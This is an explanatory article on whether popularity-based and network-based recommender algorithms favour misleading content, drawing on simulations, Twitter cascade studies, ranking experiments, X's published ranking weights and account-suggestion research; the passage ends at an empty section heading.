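# How popularity-based and network-based recommendation promotes misleading content

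## What are popularity-based and network-based recommenders, and what counts as misleading content?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a user from a large stock of news articles, posts, videos or other people's accounts. Its recommendation algorithm gives every item a score for that user, sorts the items by score and shows the top N, where N is often ten. Recommenders differ mainly in what goes into the score. A popularity-based recommender uses the number of people who have already clicked on or shared an item. A network-based recommender uses social ties, such as who follows whom.

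In *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*, Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023) simulated how false stories spread on Twitter after being recommended. Popularity-based and network-based recommenders spread them furthest, although some other recommenders included more false stories in their lists.

### Six scoring rules on one table

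Suppose seven people use a small news site. The table and headlines are invented. "Miracle cure" is false and the other articles are accurate. A seventh article, "Tax rebate", has just come out and nobody has shared it yet.

| User | Follows | Articles shared |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Gus | Tax bill, Rail strike |
| Ben | nobody | Tax bill, Rail strike, Hospital audit |
| Cleo | nobody | Tax bill, Port closure, Miracle cure |
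| Dan | nobody | Rail strike, Port closure, Miracle cure |
| Eve | nobody | Hospital audit, Miracle cure |
| Finn | nobody | Hospital audit, Miracle cure |
| Gus | Finn | Flood warning |

A most-popular recommender ranks articles by how many times they have been shared. "Miracle cure" has four shares, "Hospital audit" three, "Port closure" two and "Flood warning" one, so Ana gets "Miracle cure". Ben and Gus get the same suggestion because the recommender uses each person's history only to exclude articles they have already shared.

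Collaborative filtering uses patterns of shared interactions and ignores the text. Its user-based form finds people similar to Ana. A common measure is cosine similarity, which here is the number of articles two people have both shared, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. Ana and Ben score 2/√6, or 0.82. Cleo and Dan each score 0.41 with Ana, and the rest score zero. If the recommender uses only the nearest neighbour, Ben, it suggests "Hospital audit". If it adds up the votes of the nearest three, "Hospital audit", "Port closure" and "Miracle cure" tie, so even in this small example the result depends on the number of neighbours. Pathak and colleagues used ten.

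The item-based form compares articles by their audiences instead. "Port closure" has one sharer in common with "Tax bill" and one with "Rail strike", and its similarities to Ana's two articles add up to 0.82. "Hospital audit" gets 0.67 and "Miracle cure" 0.58, so Ana sees "Port closure". The false article, "Miracle cure", scores lowest partly because it is popular. The formula divides by audience size, so two overlaps out of four sharers count for less than two out of two.

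Matrix factorisation, the third common kind of collaborative filtering, gives each user and each article a short list of numbers, called factors, and adjusts them until multiplying a user's factors by an article's factors roughly reproduces the table. The same multiplication then gives values for the blank cells. With two factors, and with blanks treated as zeros, a plain factorisation of this table gives Ana 0.23 for "Port closure", 0.06 for "Hospital audit" and −0.12 for "Miracle cure". With a single factor, the order reverses, and "Miracle cure" leads with 0.51, followed by "Hospital audit" and "Port closure", because one factor can capture little more than how widely people share an article.

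That reversal is a small example of popularity bias, the tendency of a recommender to over-represent items that are already popular. A most-popular list has this bias by design, but a recommender that never ranks by share count can have it too, because popular items dominate the data it learns from. *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation* (Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador, 2021) describes it as a known weakness of recommendation algorithms in general that may leave users more exposed to low-quality information.

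A content-based recommender uses the text of articles to choose what to recommend. The version that Pathak and colleagues tested gives each word in an article a weight, which is high if the word is frequent in that article and rare in others. It then looks for articles whose weights are similar to those of articles the user has read. It would probably recommend "Tax rebate" to Ana. The other rules in this comparison could not have suggested that article, because nobody has shared it.

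A network-based recommender uses the list of accounts Ana follows. In the simplest version, she sees "Flood warning" because Gus, whom she follows, shared it. The simulations instead use matrix factorisation with an extra term that pulls each user's factors towards those of the accounts the user follows. Because Gus follows Finn, Gus's factors are pulled towards Finn's, so Finn's taste affects Ana's recommendations even though she doesn't follow him.

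None of these rules takes truth as an input. Only the most-popular recommender clearly showed Ana a false headline, but that result depends on which headline the example made false. If "Flood warning" had been the hoax, only the network-based recommender would have recommended it. To show that popularity or social ties favour misleading content, one has to show that misleading items already tend to have many shares or well-placed sharers.

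Some network-based systems suggest accounts instead of items. Galaz and Daume, in *How algorithms diffuse and amplify misinformation*, call these people-recommenders and distinguish them from content-recommenders such as "Trends for you". Their examples are Facebook's "People You May Know" and Twitter's "Who to Follow". If Ana follows Gus and Gus follows Finn, a simple people-recommender would suggest Finn to Ana. The suggestion itself doesn't show her any article, but if she accepts it, everything Finn shares afterward, including "Miracle cure", can reach her. The two kinds of system need separate tests because a new connection keeps exposing her to content, while a recommended item has no further effect once she scrolls past it.

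### What a live feed does

No large platform uses one of these rules alone. Software usually gathers candidate posts from several sources, a trained model predicts how the user would react to each, and a formula turns the predictions into a ranking. Facebook's main feed works this way. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions, such as how long a user will look at a post, and the signals behind them, all meant to select content the user is likely to engage with. Engagement here means recorded clicks, likes, replies and shares.

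X, formerly Twitter, has published far more about its recommender than its rivals have. In its May 2026 code documentation, X (2026) describes two main sources of posts for the "For You" feed. The first is recent posts from accounts the user follows. The second is a search of posts from everyone else. One neural network turns the user's features and engagement history into a vector, another turns each post into a vector, and the system fetches the posts whose vectors are closest to the user's. For each candidate post from either source, a larger model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, blocking the author and reporting the post. The post's final score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight.

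In August 2026 X added the working weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, gives 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. For example, a viewer might have a 0.1 probability of liking a post, 0.01 of replying, 0.001 of copying the link and 0.00005 of reporting it. The post's score from those four actions is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.012, or about 0.108. If the viewer does not follow the author, X multiplies the score by 0.75, reducing it to 0.081.

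The weights multiply a viewer's predicted actions, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. X explained this the next day, Antipov recounts, after many readers of the code took the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. The formula is therefore not a popularity-based recommender.

Popularity and social ties also enter X's system in other ways. The accounts a user follows supply one of the two pools of candidates, and the 0.75 factor further favours that pool. According to X's documentation, the system also fetches engagement counts and mutual-follow scores for each candidate, though it is unclear how much the model relies on them. The older code that X released in September 2025 had similar inputs. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced that code backwards from the finished timeline. They found that the ranking model received a reputation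 score computed from the follow graph with PageRank, a method that rates an account highly when highly rated accounts follow it. They also found a small popularity threshold within the personalised ranking, because the system looked up a measure of similarity between viewer and post only for posts with at least nine likes.

X's published code is incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 components that the 2025 code needed to run but X had withheld, including the ranking models and the real values of 30 weights, which were all set to zero in the public files. Their audit does not cover the rewritten system that X released in January 2026, which also came without weights, model parameters or training data, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The August release supplied the weights and the code that trains the model. *What's missing* (2026), a guide to that release,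 lists the trained model's parameters, the stored data on who follows whom and several cutoffs as still absent. The guide is anonymous and therefore a weak source, but it is consistent with the other accounts.

An outsider can therefore check the arithmetic applied to the predictions but cannot reproduce the predictions. Finding out whether a false post would get a higher predicted reply rate than a true one requires measurement on the running platform. The public numbers also go out of date quickly. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who follows every release, reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 some months later, that the weight of a like rose to about 0.71, and that a reply between two people who follow each other now counts 20. If that last figure is right, the formula now includes whether two users follow each other.

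### Misinformation, disinformation and who applies the label

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the sharer's intent. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread in order to deceive. The distinction matters for law and for blame, but most studies of recommenders cannot use it because records of who shared what don't include intent. Pathak and colleagues note that "fake news" strictly implies deceit, but then treat it as a synonym for misinformation. Here, "misleading content" covers both misinformation and disinformation.

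Definitions of misleading content vary in breadth. Fernández and colleagues include hyper-partisan content, pseudoscience and clickbait headlines as well as hoaxes, conspiracy theories and false news. Under their definition, a one-sided article whose sentences are all accurate would be misleading, though it might well pass a fact-check. Because clickbait is written to attract clicks, if a study includes it, part of any link between misleading content and engagement follows from the definition.

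Researchers usually identify misleading content in one of two ways. The first is to judge each claim or article individually. Pathak and colleagues used two sets of labels of this kind. One came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website where journalists and experts examine individual stories. The other came from reviews that score health news from 0 to 5, with anything below 3 counted as misinformation. The second way is to rate whole sources, using a list of untrustworthy websites and counting every link to one of them as misleading.

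Labeling items one by one is precise, but it covers few of them. Fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people post, and they tend to choose stories that look doubtful and are already spreading. In the PolitiFact data, 322 of 542 articles (59%) are fake, a much higher share than in any ordinary news feed. If fact-checkers pick up false stories because they have spread, the false stories in the data will be popular ones, and a popularity-based recommender will look worse than it would on a fair sample of falsehoods. Verdicts also arrive late, and reworded copies of a false claim can escape the label. Labels based on scores depend on a cutoff, so a health story scoring 2.9 is classified differently from one scoring 3.0, and a story can score low for weak reporting without being false.

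Source ratings can classify millions of posts at once because they require only the web address, but they produce errors in both directions. Suppose an untrustworthy site publishes 100 articles, 30 of them false, while reputable outlets publish 1,000, of which 10 are false. Source ratings would flag all 100 articles from the untrustworthy site, including the 70 that aren't false, and miss the 10 false articles from reputable outlets. They also can't classify posts that contain only text, a screenshot or a video. So when a study finds that a feed shows more links to untrustworthy sites, those extra links may lead to false articles or to accurate ones.

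### More misleading content than what?

Saying that a recommender promotes misleading content means comparing its recommendations with a baseline, and the toy table contains several. A most-popular list of three for Ana would hold "Miracle cure", "Hospital audit" and "Port closure", so a third of it is misleading. That proportion is higher than among all the articles, where one in seven is false, and higher than in the site's total sharing, where "Miracle cure" accounts for 4 of 16 shares. It is also higher than in Ana's own history, which contains nothing false.

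Eve gets the opposite result. Half of what she has shared is misleading. The same popularity-based recommender, leaving out what she has already shared, offers her "Tax bill", "Rail strike" and "Port closure", none of which is false. This list is an improvement on her own sharing history. The result of a study that averages over users will therefore depend on how many users like Ana and how many like Eve it sampled.

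Experiments on live platforms usually use a chronological feed as the baseline, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. This is sensible because platforms have offered such feeds and users know them, but it isn't neutral, because the feed already selects every post by social ties. Comparing it with an engagement-based ranking therefore measures what the ranking adds to the network's effect and leaves out the network's effect itself.

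## Why can ranking by popularity favour misleading items?

A popularity-based recommender favours misleading items only if it turns small early leads in clicks or shares into large, lasting ones, and misleading items get those early leads more often than accurate items do. Popularity rankings would magnify early leads even if every item were true. Whether misleading items get more of the early leads depends on what people click on and share, and the evidence on this is more disputed than the evidence that rankings magnify leads.

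### How an early lead locks in

Suppose a site shows two articles, one accurate and one misleading, and puts the one with more clicks on top. Of every 1,000 views, the top slot gets 800 and the second slot gets 200. People who see the accurate article click on it 5% of the time, and people who see the misleading one click on it 6% of the time. If the misleading article leads, it gains 48 clicks per 1,000 views while the accurate one gains 10. If the accurate article leads, it gains 40 and the misleading one gains 12. The lead grows in both cases, and the misleading article would need a click rate above 20% to catch up from the second slot, because the top slot gets four times the views. Sociologists use the term "cumulative advantage" for this process, in which early success brings exposure that leads to more success.

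The first few clicks therefore matter a great deal, and they are partly luck. Say the site splits its first 1,000 views evenly before it starts ranking. The misleading article can expect 30 clicks and the accurate one 25, but counts this small vary a lot by chance. The misleading article would finish this trial ahead about 73% of the time and the accurate one about 22%, with ties making up the rest. With equal click rates, each would be equally likely to lead. (People can also buy or coordinate the first clicks, in which case luck hardly comes into it.)

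The best-known experiment on cumulative advantage is *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants also saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and zero downloads, so the researchers could compare how the songs' popularity developed from the same starting point.

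Salganik and colleagues ran this experiment twice. In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order, so other listeners could influence them only through the download counts. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column sorted by downloads, as in a most-popular recommender. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, where people chose alone. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly in the worlds, and those that did worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

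Each world in the second experiment collected only about 21 downloads per song, which left plenty of room for luck to affect the results. The layout changed along with the sorting between the two experiments, and the share of women among participants went from 36% to 74%, so sorting may not explain all of the difference in results. More importantly, songs are neither true nor false. Music Lab is good evidence that popularity ranking makes success more arbitrary, but an arbitrary ranking will sometimes put accurate items on top as well as false ones.

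A later experiment, *Leading the Herd astray*, tested the effect of a fake early lead. The researchers inverted the songs' true popularity, so that 12,207 participants saw unpopular songs presented as popular and popular songs as unpopular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole.

### When popularity helps quality

If many people independently pick an item, its popularity is some evidence that it is worth picking. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) built a simple model to find out when choosing popular items leads people to better ones.

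In the model, each item has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, and simulated users pick one item at a time. With probability β, a user picks by popularity, and the chance of picking the item at rank r is proportional to r^−α. Otherwise, the chance of picking an item is proportional to its quality. Every pick adds one to the item's popularity, which updates the ranking for the next user.

β sets how often popularity drives the choice, and α sets how steeply attention falls from one rank to the next. At α = 0, rank makes no difference. At α = 1, the top item is twice as likely to be picked as the second, and at α = 3 it is eight times as likely. The 800/200 split in the two-article example corresponds to α = 2.

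For each setting, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a million picks and measured the average quality of the items picked. The average is about 2/3 if users ignore popularity and 1/2 if they choose only by popularity, which is no better than picking at random. Combining quality and popularity can give a higher average than either alone, and the best result came at α = 1 and β of about 0.4. Picking by quality is noisy in this model, since an item of quality 0.9 is only three times as likely to be chosen as one of quality 0.3. A popularity ranking combines thousands of these noisy choices and directs later users to the items that were picked most.

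The benefit disappears at both extremes of α. If α is low, popularity-based picks scatter over the whole list and dilute the quality-based ones. If α is high, the ranking settles before good items have had enough picks to rise, and average quality stops improving early. In *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022) also found a harmful and a benign regime, using a model where users can recognise the best item only within a random subset. In the benign regime, a little effort by users is enough to make the popularity ranking fully match the quality ranking.

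Nematzadeh and colleagues define an item's quality as the probability that a user picks it without knowing how popular it is. The Music Lab experiment measured quality in much the same way, by downloads among people choosing alone. That is reasonable for songs, but for news it means that an invented story counts as better than an accurate report if more people would click on it unprompted. The settings in which popularity "promotes quality" are therefore the ones in which it most reliably promotes appealing falsehoods. The same settings favour accurate reports if people find those more appealing.

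### Counting likes and shares as well as clicks

The result also depends on which actions add to an item's popularity, because people who like and share are not a random sample of readers. *Ranking for engagement*, a 2026 article by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models the consequences mathematically.

In this model, the truth is a point on a line, which might represent the net benefit of a vaccine. Users' beliefs and articles' claims both follow bell curves centred on the truth. Users mostly click on articles from their own side of the midpoint, and they click more on articles that rank higher. After clicking, a user may "highlight" (like or share) the article if its claim is close to the user's belief. Users with more extreme beliefs are more likely to highlight. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η.

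Germano and colleagues derive an approximate formula in which the clicks going to articles at position y are proportional to (1 + η·μ(y))·f(y), where f(y) is how common such articles are and μ(y) is the number of highlights they attract per click. Suppose moderate articles get 0.02 highlights per click and extreme ones get 0.10. If η is 0, the term in brackets is 1 for both, so clicks depend only on how common the articles are and cluster around the truth. If η is 100, the term is 3 for moderate articles and 11 for extreme ones.

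In the simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the articles people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. When every user was equally likely to highlight, the same change reduced the distance from 2.4 to 1.7. Most users in this model are near the truth, so highlights push accurate articles up if everybody highlights at the same rate. Raising η increases the distance only when the model assumes that extreme users highlight more.

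The model also assumes that the truth sits in the middle of opinion, which makes being extreme the same as being wrong. On a question where most people are mistaken, rewarding moderate articles would not bring readers closer to the truth.

The authors also look for the predicted effect in survey data. In January 2018 Facebook introduced a ranking change called "Meaningful Social Interactions", which gave more weight to reactions, comments and shares. Among 26,558 Italians interviewed between June 2017 and June 2018, those who used the internet to form political opinions became about five percentage points more likely, relative to other respondents, to place themselves outside the political centre. This only weakly supports a claim about falsehood, because the survey measured political position, internet use was a proxy for Facebook use, and Italy's general election in March 2018 could also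 have contributed to the shift.

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) first showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten articles about a single event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. Each person clicked on one article and then said whether they would like or share it. About half of the people with strong views on either side said they would, compared with 30 to 40% of moderates and centrists. This supports the assumption that people with strong views are more likely to highlight the articles they click on.

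Next, 1,534 people used lists that changed in response to earlier participants' choices. When only clicks counted, centrist articles rose to an average position of 2.4 out of ten, while extreme-left and extreme-right articles averaged 6.0 and 7.7. The other version gave left, centre and right users separate rankings and counted each highlight as 100 extra clicks. In the ranking for right-leaning users, extreme-right articles averaged 3.2 and centrist ones 5.5. Clicks on extreme articles from the user's own side rose by about 20%. The experiment changed personalisation and the value of highlights together, so it cannot separate their effects, though personalisation had the larger effect in the accompanying simulations. The experiment also measured the political stance of outlets and did not check whether any article was false.

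The click-only result is the more interesting one for popularity-based recommendation. A plain most-clicked list did not favour the extremes at all.

D'Ignazi and colleagues also estimated that moving up one place made an article only 9% more likely to get the click, far less than the fourfold advantage in the two-article example. With a 9% advantage, an accurate article in the top position gains 26 clicks per 1,000 views while the misleading one below it gains 29, so the misleading article eventually overtakes it. The article with the higher click rate wins wherever it starts. Position effects are probably steeper in phone feeds than in a short list in a paid study. But steeper effects mainly make the outcome depend more on luck, which is as likely to help accurate items as misleading ones, so a systematic advantage for misleading items has to come from their appeal.

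### Do false items attract more engagement?

For a long time, the standard evidence that misleading items tend to be more popular came from Twitter. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, each made up of an original tweet and its unbroken chain of retweets. About 3 million people took part in the cascades, and six fact-checking organisations had given verdicts on the stories.

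True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. After controlling for the original account's age, activity, followers and verified status, falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true stories. People who spread false news had fewer followers on average, so well-connected sharers cannot explain the difference. Bots cannot explain it either, because they sped up true and false news equally.

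"The spread of true and false news online" favours novelty as the explanation for why false stories spread further than true ones on Twitter. The study compared the stories with tweets that about 5,000 of the sharers could have seen in the 60 days before sharing, and the false stories differed more from those tweets than the true ones did. Replies to false stories also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust. The paper does not claim that novelty causes the retweets.

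If a 70% gap held generally, popularity ranking would easily meet the condition for favouring falsehood. In the two-article example, if the misleading article had a click rate of 8.5% and the other had 5%, the misleading article would win the even trial about 98% of the time. There are several reasons not to assume that the gap holds generally.

Because fact-checkers pick doubtful stories, even the true ones in this sample may spread differently from ordinary accurate news. Retweet counts also depend on how many people saw each tweet. If Twitter was already showing popular tweets to more people, its ranking would have caused part of the gap between true and false stories, whereas the relevant gap here is the one that exists before any ranking.

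The effect of ranking by popularity also depends on whether a recommender counts shares of each tweet or of the whole story. Vosoughi and colleagues report that true stories were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades, each starting from a different tweet, but that false stories travelled further in each cascade. A recommender that ranks individual tweets by retweets would therefore tend to put false ones near the top, while one that ranks stories by their total shares might not.

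*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), by Juul and Ugander, revised part of the original finding by comparing true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people. According to Stanford News (2021), if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart from the pattern of their spread. False news had seemed to travel in unusually deep chains because its cascades were larger, and larger cascades of any kind tend to be deeper. The remaining difference is mainly in infectiousness, or how readily people pass a story on.

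This finding of no gap applies only to the shape of the spread. The difference in totals remains, and it affects a popularity-based recommender because the recommender uses totals and ignores shape.

Counting how many people shared a story is also more reliable than tracing how it spread, because researchers usually have to infer who passed it to whom and have no record of the true path to check against. In Twitter and Bluesky data, *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) found that reconstructing the paths significantly changed which users appeared influential.

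There is direct evidence for an engagement gap, but it covers only contested stories on one platform and ends in 2017. The more recent experiments with ranked news lists measured political extremity, which is at best a rough stand-in for falsehood.

### What visible counts add

Most platforms show the number of likes and shares next to each post, so popularity can influence readers directly as well as through ranking. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, measured this direct influence separately from the effect of position. In September 2026 they had 204 Americans choose one of ten news articles on each of four political topics. They randomly assigned each article's position and displayed likes and shares, so neither depended on the article's merits.

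In one study, articles with the highest like count got 21% of clicks and those with the lowest got 7.2%. Articles in the top position got 17.8%, and those at the bottom got 7.8%. Like counts alone predicted people's choices better than either position or the match between a reader's politics and the article's. The study probably overstates the effect somewhat, because the researchers made the counts range from a handful of likes to thousands so that the differences would be easy to notice.

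When a popularity ranking displays its like counts, the top article benefits from both its position and having the most likes. The model in D'Ignazi and colleagues multiplies these effects, so on these figures the top article would be six or seven times as likely to be clicked as the bottom one, leaving aside any effect of the headlines. Showing the counts therefore makes a popularity ranking behave more like the 800/200 example, where an early lead is hard to reverse.

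Whether high counts also make people less careful about truth is contested. The 2026 experiment cites an article by Avram and colleagues (2020) titled *Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation*, but it can't settle the question itself, because it did not sort its articles into true and false or give readers a way to check them. Its participants could have been using the counts sensibly, as a hint about which article was worth reading. To show carelessness, an experiment would have to find that high counts increase belief in false items, or sharing of them, more than they do for true ones.

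### The assumption that has to hold

Popularity ranking favours misleading items only if they attract more of whatever action the ranking counts, per view, than the accurate items competing with them, and do so early, before the order settles. If the click rates in the two-article example were reversed, the accurate article would win the even trial 73% of the time, and the ranking would then help it stay ahead. If the rates were equal, the ranking would promote some misleading items and demote others by chance.

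This assumption can hold for some topics, platforms or types of engagement but not others. Germano and colleagues expect it to fail for much non-political content, where people with extreme opinions are no more active than anyone else. The rise of centrist articles under click-only ranking suggests that it can also hold for shares but not for clicks. Ranking by a signal other than raw counts, such as the political diversity of an item's audience, changes the assumption. In a feed that ranks by predicted engagement, as X's does, a post doesn't need an early lead, but the feed still favours misleading posts only if people are more likely to react to them.

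Even where misleading items have no general advantage, popularity ranking makes individual ones hard to displace. If the misleading article is already on top when a fact-check appears, then with an 800/200 split, its click rate would have to fall from 6% to below 1.25% before the accurate article began to catch up.

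## Why can ranking by social connections favour misleading items?

A popularity-based recommender shows nearly the same items to everyone, while a network-based one shows similar items to people who are connected to each other. This helps an item spread if people tend to share things that several of their contacts have already shared. Account suggestions such as "Who to Follow" work more slowly, by changing who is connected to whom. Ranking by social connections favours misleading items only if repeated exposure helps them more than it helps accurate ones, or if the people who share them are in parts of the network that the recommender favours.

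### How connected users get similar recommendations

Jamali and Ester (2010), in *A Matrix Factorization Technique with Trust Propagation for Recommendation in Social Networks*, set out a matrix factorisation of the kind that simulations use as a network-based recommender. It looks for the factors that make this total as small as possible:

L = ½ Σ (R_ui − g(U_u·V_i))² + (λ_U/2) Σ |U_u|² + (λ_V/2) Σ |V_i|² + (λ_T/2) Σ |U_u − Σ_v T_uv U_v|²

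- The first term is the prediction error. R_ui is the rating that user u gave item i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. U_u and V_i are the factors of the user and the item, and g squeezes their product into the same range. The sum covers only ratings that exist.
- The second and third terms penalise large factors, so that the model doesn't fit itself too closely to a handful of ratings.
- The last term brings in the network. T_uv is the trust that user u places in user v, scaled so that each user's trust adds up to 1. With ordinary follow links, the inner sum is the average of the factors of everyone u follows, and the term penalises u for differing from that average.

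The weight λ_T sets how much the network matters. The method behaves like ordinary matrix factorisation when λ_T is close to zero, but a very large value makes matching a user's contacts count for more than matching the user's own ratings. "Trust" here means only that a link exists, so if a user follows just one account, that account has the user's full trust even if it posts nothing but hoaxes.

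The network term has the strongest effect on newcomers. If a user has rated nothing and has no followers, only the size penalty and the network term involve that user's factors. Their sum is smallest when the factors equal λ_T/(λ_U + λ_T) times the average of the factors of the accounts the user follows. Jamali and Ester set λ_U to 0.1 and got their best results on Epinions, a product review site, with λ_T at 5, which makes the newcomer's factors 98% of the average. Shrinking every factor by 2% does not change the order of the items, so a newcomer who follows one account gets the same ranking as that account.

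A good reason to use social connections in a recommender is that they improve predictions for users who have rated few items. On both Epinions and Flixster, a film site, more than half of the users who had rated anything had given fewer than five ratings. Compared with ordinary matrix factorisation, the method cut the typical prediction error on Epinions by 14% for these users and by about 9% for all users. If it works similarly for news, someone who joins a platform and follows three accounts that like false stories will get recommendations for false stories before showing any interest in them.

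Live feeds have used the network more loosely. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the feed algorithm X published in 2023 found some posts from accounts the user didn't follow by searching the graph of users and its communities.

### When it helps to reach neighbours

In a simple example, 12 users are arranged like the hours on a clock face. Each is connected to the two nearest users on each side, so user 12 is connected to users 10, 11, 1 and 2. Each user shares a story as soon as two of their four neighbours have shared it.

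Suppose a recommender shows the story to users 12 and 1, and both share it. Users 11 and 2 now have two sharing neighbours each, so they share it too. Then 10 and 3 do the same, and after five rounds the story has reached all 12 users. If the recommender had picked users 12 and 6 instead, eight users would have had one sharing neighbour each and two would have had none, so no one else would have shared the story.

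With the first seed user fixed, the story reaches everyone if the second is within four places on either side. On a ring of 12 users, 8 of the 11 possible positions meet this condition, so a random choice would usually succeed. On a ring of 1,000 with the same rule, only 8 of 999 do, or 0.8%. With two seeds on the larger ring, a recommender that picks recipients at random would almost never start a spread, while one that gives neighbours the same items could do so routinely.

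The advantage reverses if one exposure is enough to make a user share. The adjacent users 12 and 1 have only four other neighbours between them because some of their neighbours are the same, whereas the opposite users 12 and 6 have eight. Both pairs still reach the whole ring of 12, but the adjacent pair takes three rounds and the opposite pair takes two. If each exposure has an independent 10% chance of leading to a share, the expected number of new sharers in the first round is 0.8 for the opposite pair but 0.58 for the adjacent pair, because some of the adjacent pair's exposures go to people who have already had one.

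Real sharing probably lies between these two cases. Let p be the chance that someone shares after seeing one neighbour do so, and q the chance after seeing two. In the first round, the adjacent pair produces an average of 2p + 2q new sharers and the opposite pair produces 8p, so the adjacent pair does better only if q is more than three times p. If the exposures act independently, q is slightly less than twice p, and the adjacent pair never does better. For it to do so, seeing a second neighbour share must make the story more convincing or make sharing it feel safer, beyond giving people another chance to notice it.

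Some experimental evidence supports this kind of reinforcement. In *The spread of behavior in an online social network experiment*, Centola put people into artificial online health communities and found that they were much more likely to take up a behaviour when several neighbours had done so. *Spreading Behavior Online* reports that, on average, 54% of participants adopted a new health tool in clustered networks, compared with 38% in networks with randomised ties. But resharing a headline takes less effort than adopting a health tool, so a second exposure may add much less.

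Misleading items would benefit in particular only if the ratio of q to p were higher for false stories than for true ones. Juul and Ugander found that true and false Twitter cascades of equal size had the same shape, which gives no evidence of such a difference. If false stories mostly need only one exposure to spread, showing them to neighbours is a poor way to spread them.

### How account suggestions choose people

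Most account recommenders start with friends of friends, the people whom a user's contacts follow. These recommenders rely on triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a mutual contact to connect. They can then rank the candidates using various scores.

Suppose a user has ten contacts, and two strangers, Petra and Quentin, are candidates. She and Petra share two contacts, one with 4 connections and one with 100. She and Quentin share three contacts, each with 100 connections.

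| Score | How it works | Petra | Quentin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | Counts mutual contacts | 2 | 3 |
| Adamic–Adar | Adds 1/ln(k) for each mutual contact with k connections | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Resource allocation | Adds 1/k for each mutual contact | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Two-step random walk | Chance of arriving by picking a random contact, then a random connection of that contact | 0.026 | 0.003 |

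A plain count of mutual contacts favours Quentin, but the other scores favour Petra, because a mutual contact with four connections is stronger evidence of a shared circle than one with a hundred. The two-step random walk score is the resource allocation score divided by the user's number of contacts, so both rank people in the same order for any one user. Longer walks can reach people who have no mutual contact with the user. Some friend-of-friend recommenders skip these scores and rank everyone two steps away by popularity.

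These scores give less weight to popular go-betweens, but popular candidates still do well because they are among the friends of friends of so many people. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) proved in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* that in a randomly wired network, the chance of a two-step walk ending at a given account is almost exactly its number of followers divided by the total number of links. An account with 100,000 followers would therefore appear in a thousand times as many suggestions as one with 100. Although each user gets a personal list, the system as a whole behaves like a popularity-based recommender.

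Su and colleagues tested this using Twitter's "Who to Follow", which created millions of connections a day, according to *WTF* by Gupta, Goel and colleagues. Twitter launched the feature in July 2010, and the number of new follow links per day rose from 7.7 million in the four weeks before to 9.5 million in the four weeks after. Accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers gained followers about 15% faster than before, while those with more than 100,000 did so about 50% faster. Users were also more likely to accept suggestions of popular accounts, which added to the algorithm's effect. In other networks, the gap between popular and less popular accounts may take time to appear. In the simulations in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions could make the distribution of connections more equal at first and much less equal later, and the effects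 could persist after the suggestions stopped.

*New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) warns that follow suggestions could boost popular accounts that spread misinformation. Such suggestions would also boost popular accounts that spread accurate news, so they would systematically favour misinformation only if popular accounts share worse information than others do.

A large comparison suggests that well-connected people are not especially likely to spread falsehoods. In *Friends as Sensors*, Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026) collected about 27 million tweets from random users and 31 million from the accounts those users retweet, centred on the 2024 US election. The retweeted accounts had about 175 times as many views on average. Their news links had a median score of 91.25 from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites out of 100, compared with 90 for the random users. When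 a rated link appeared in both groups, the retweeted accounts posted it a median of 70 minutes earlier, regardless of the site's score. Site ratings are an imperfect measure of whether content is misleading, and fewer than 4% of the tweets in either group had one.

### Like-minded neighbourhoods

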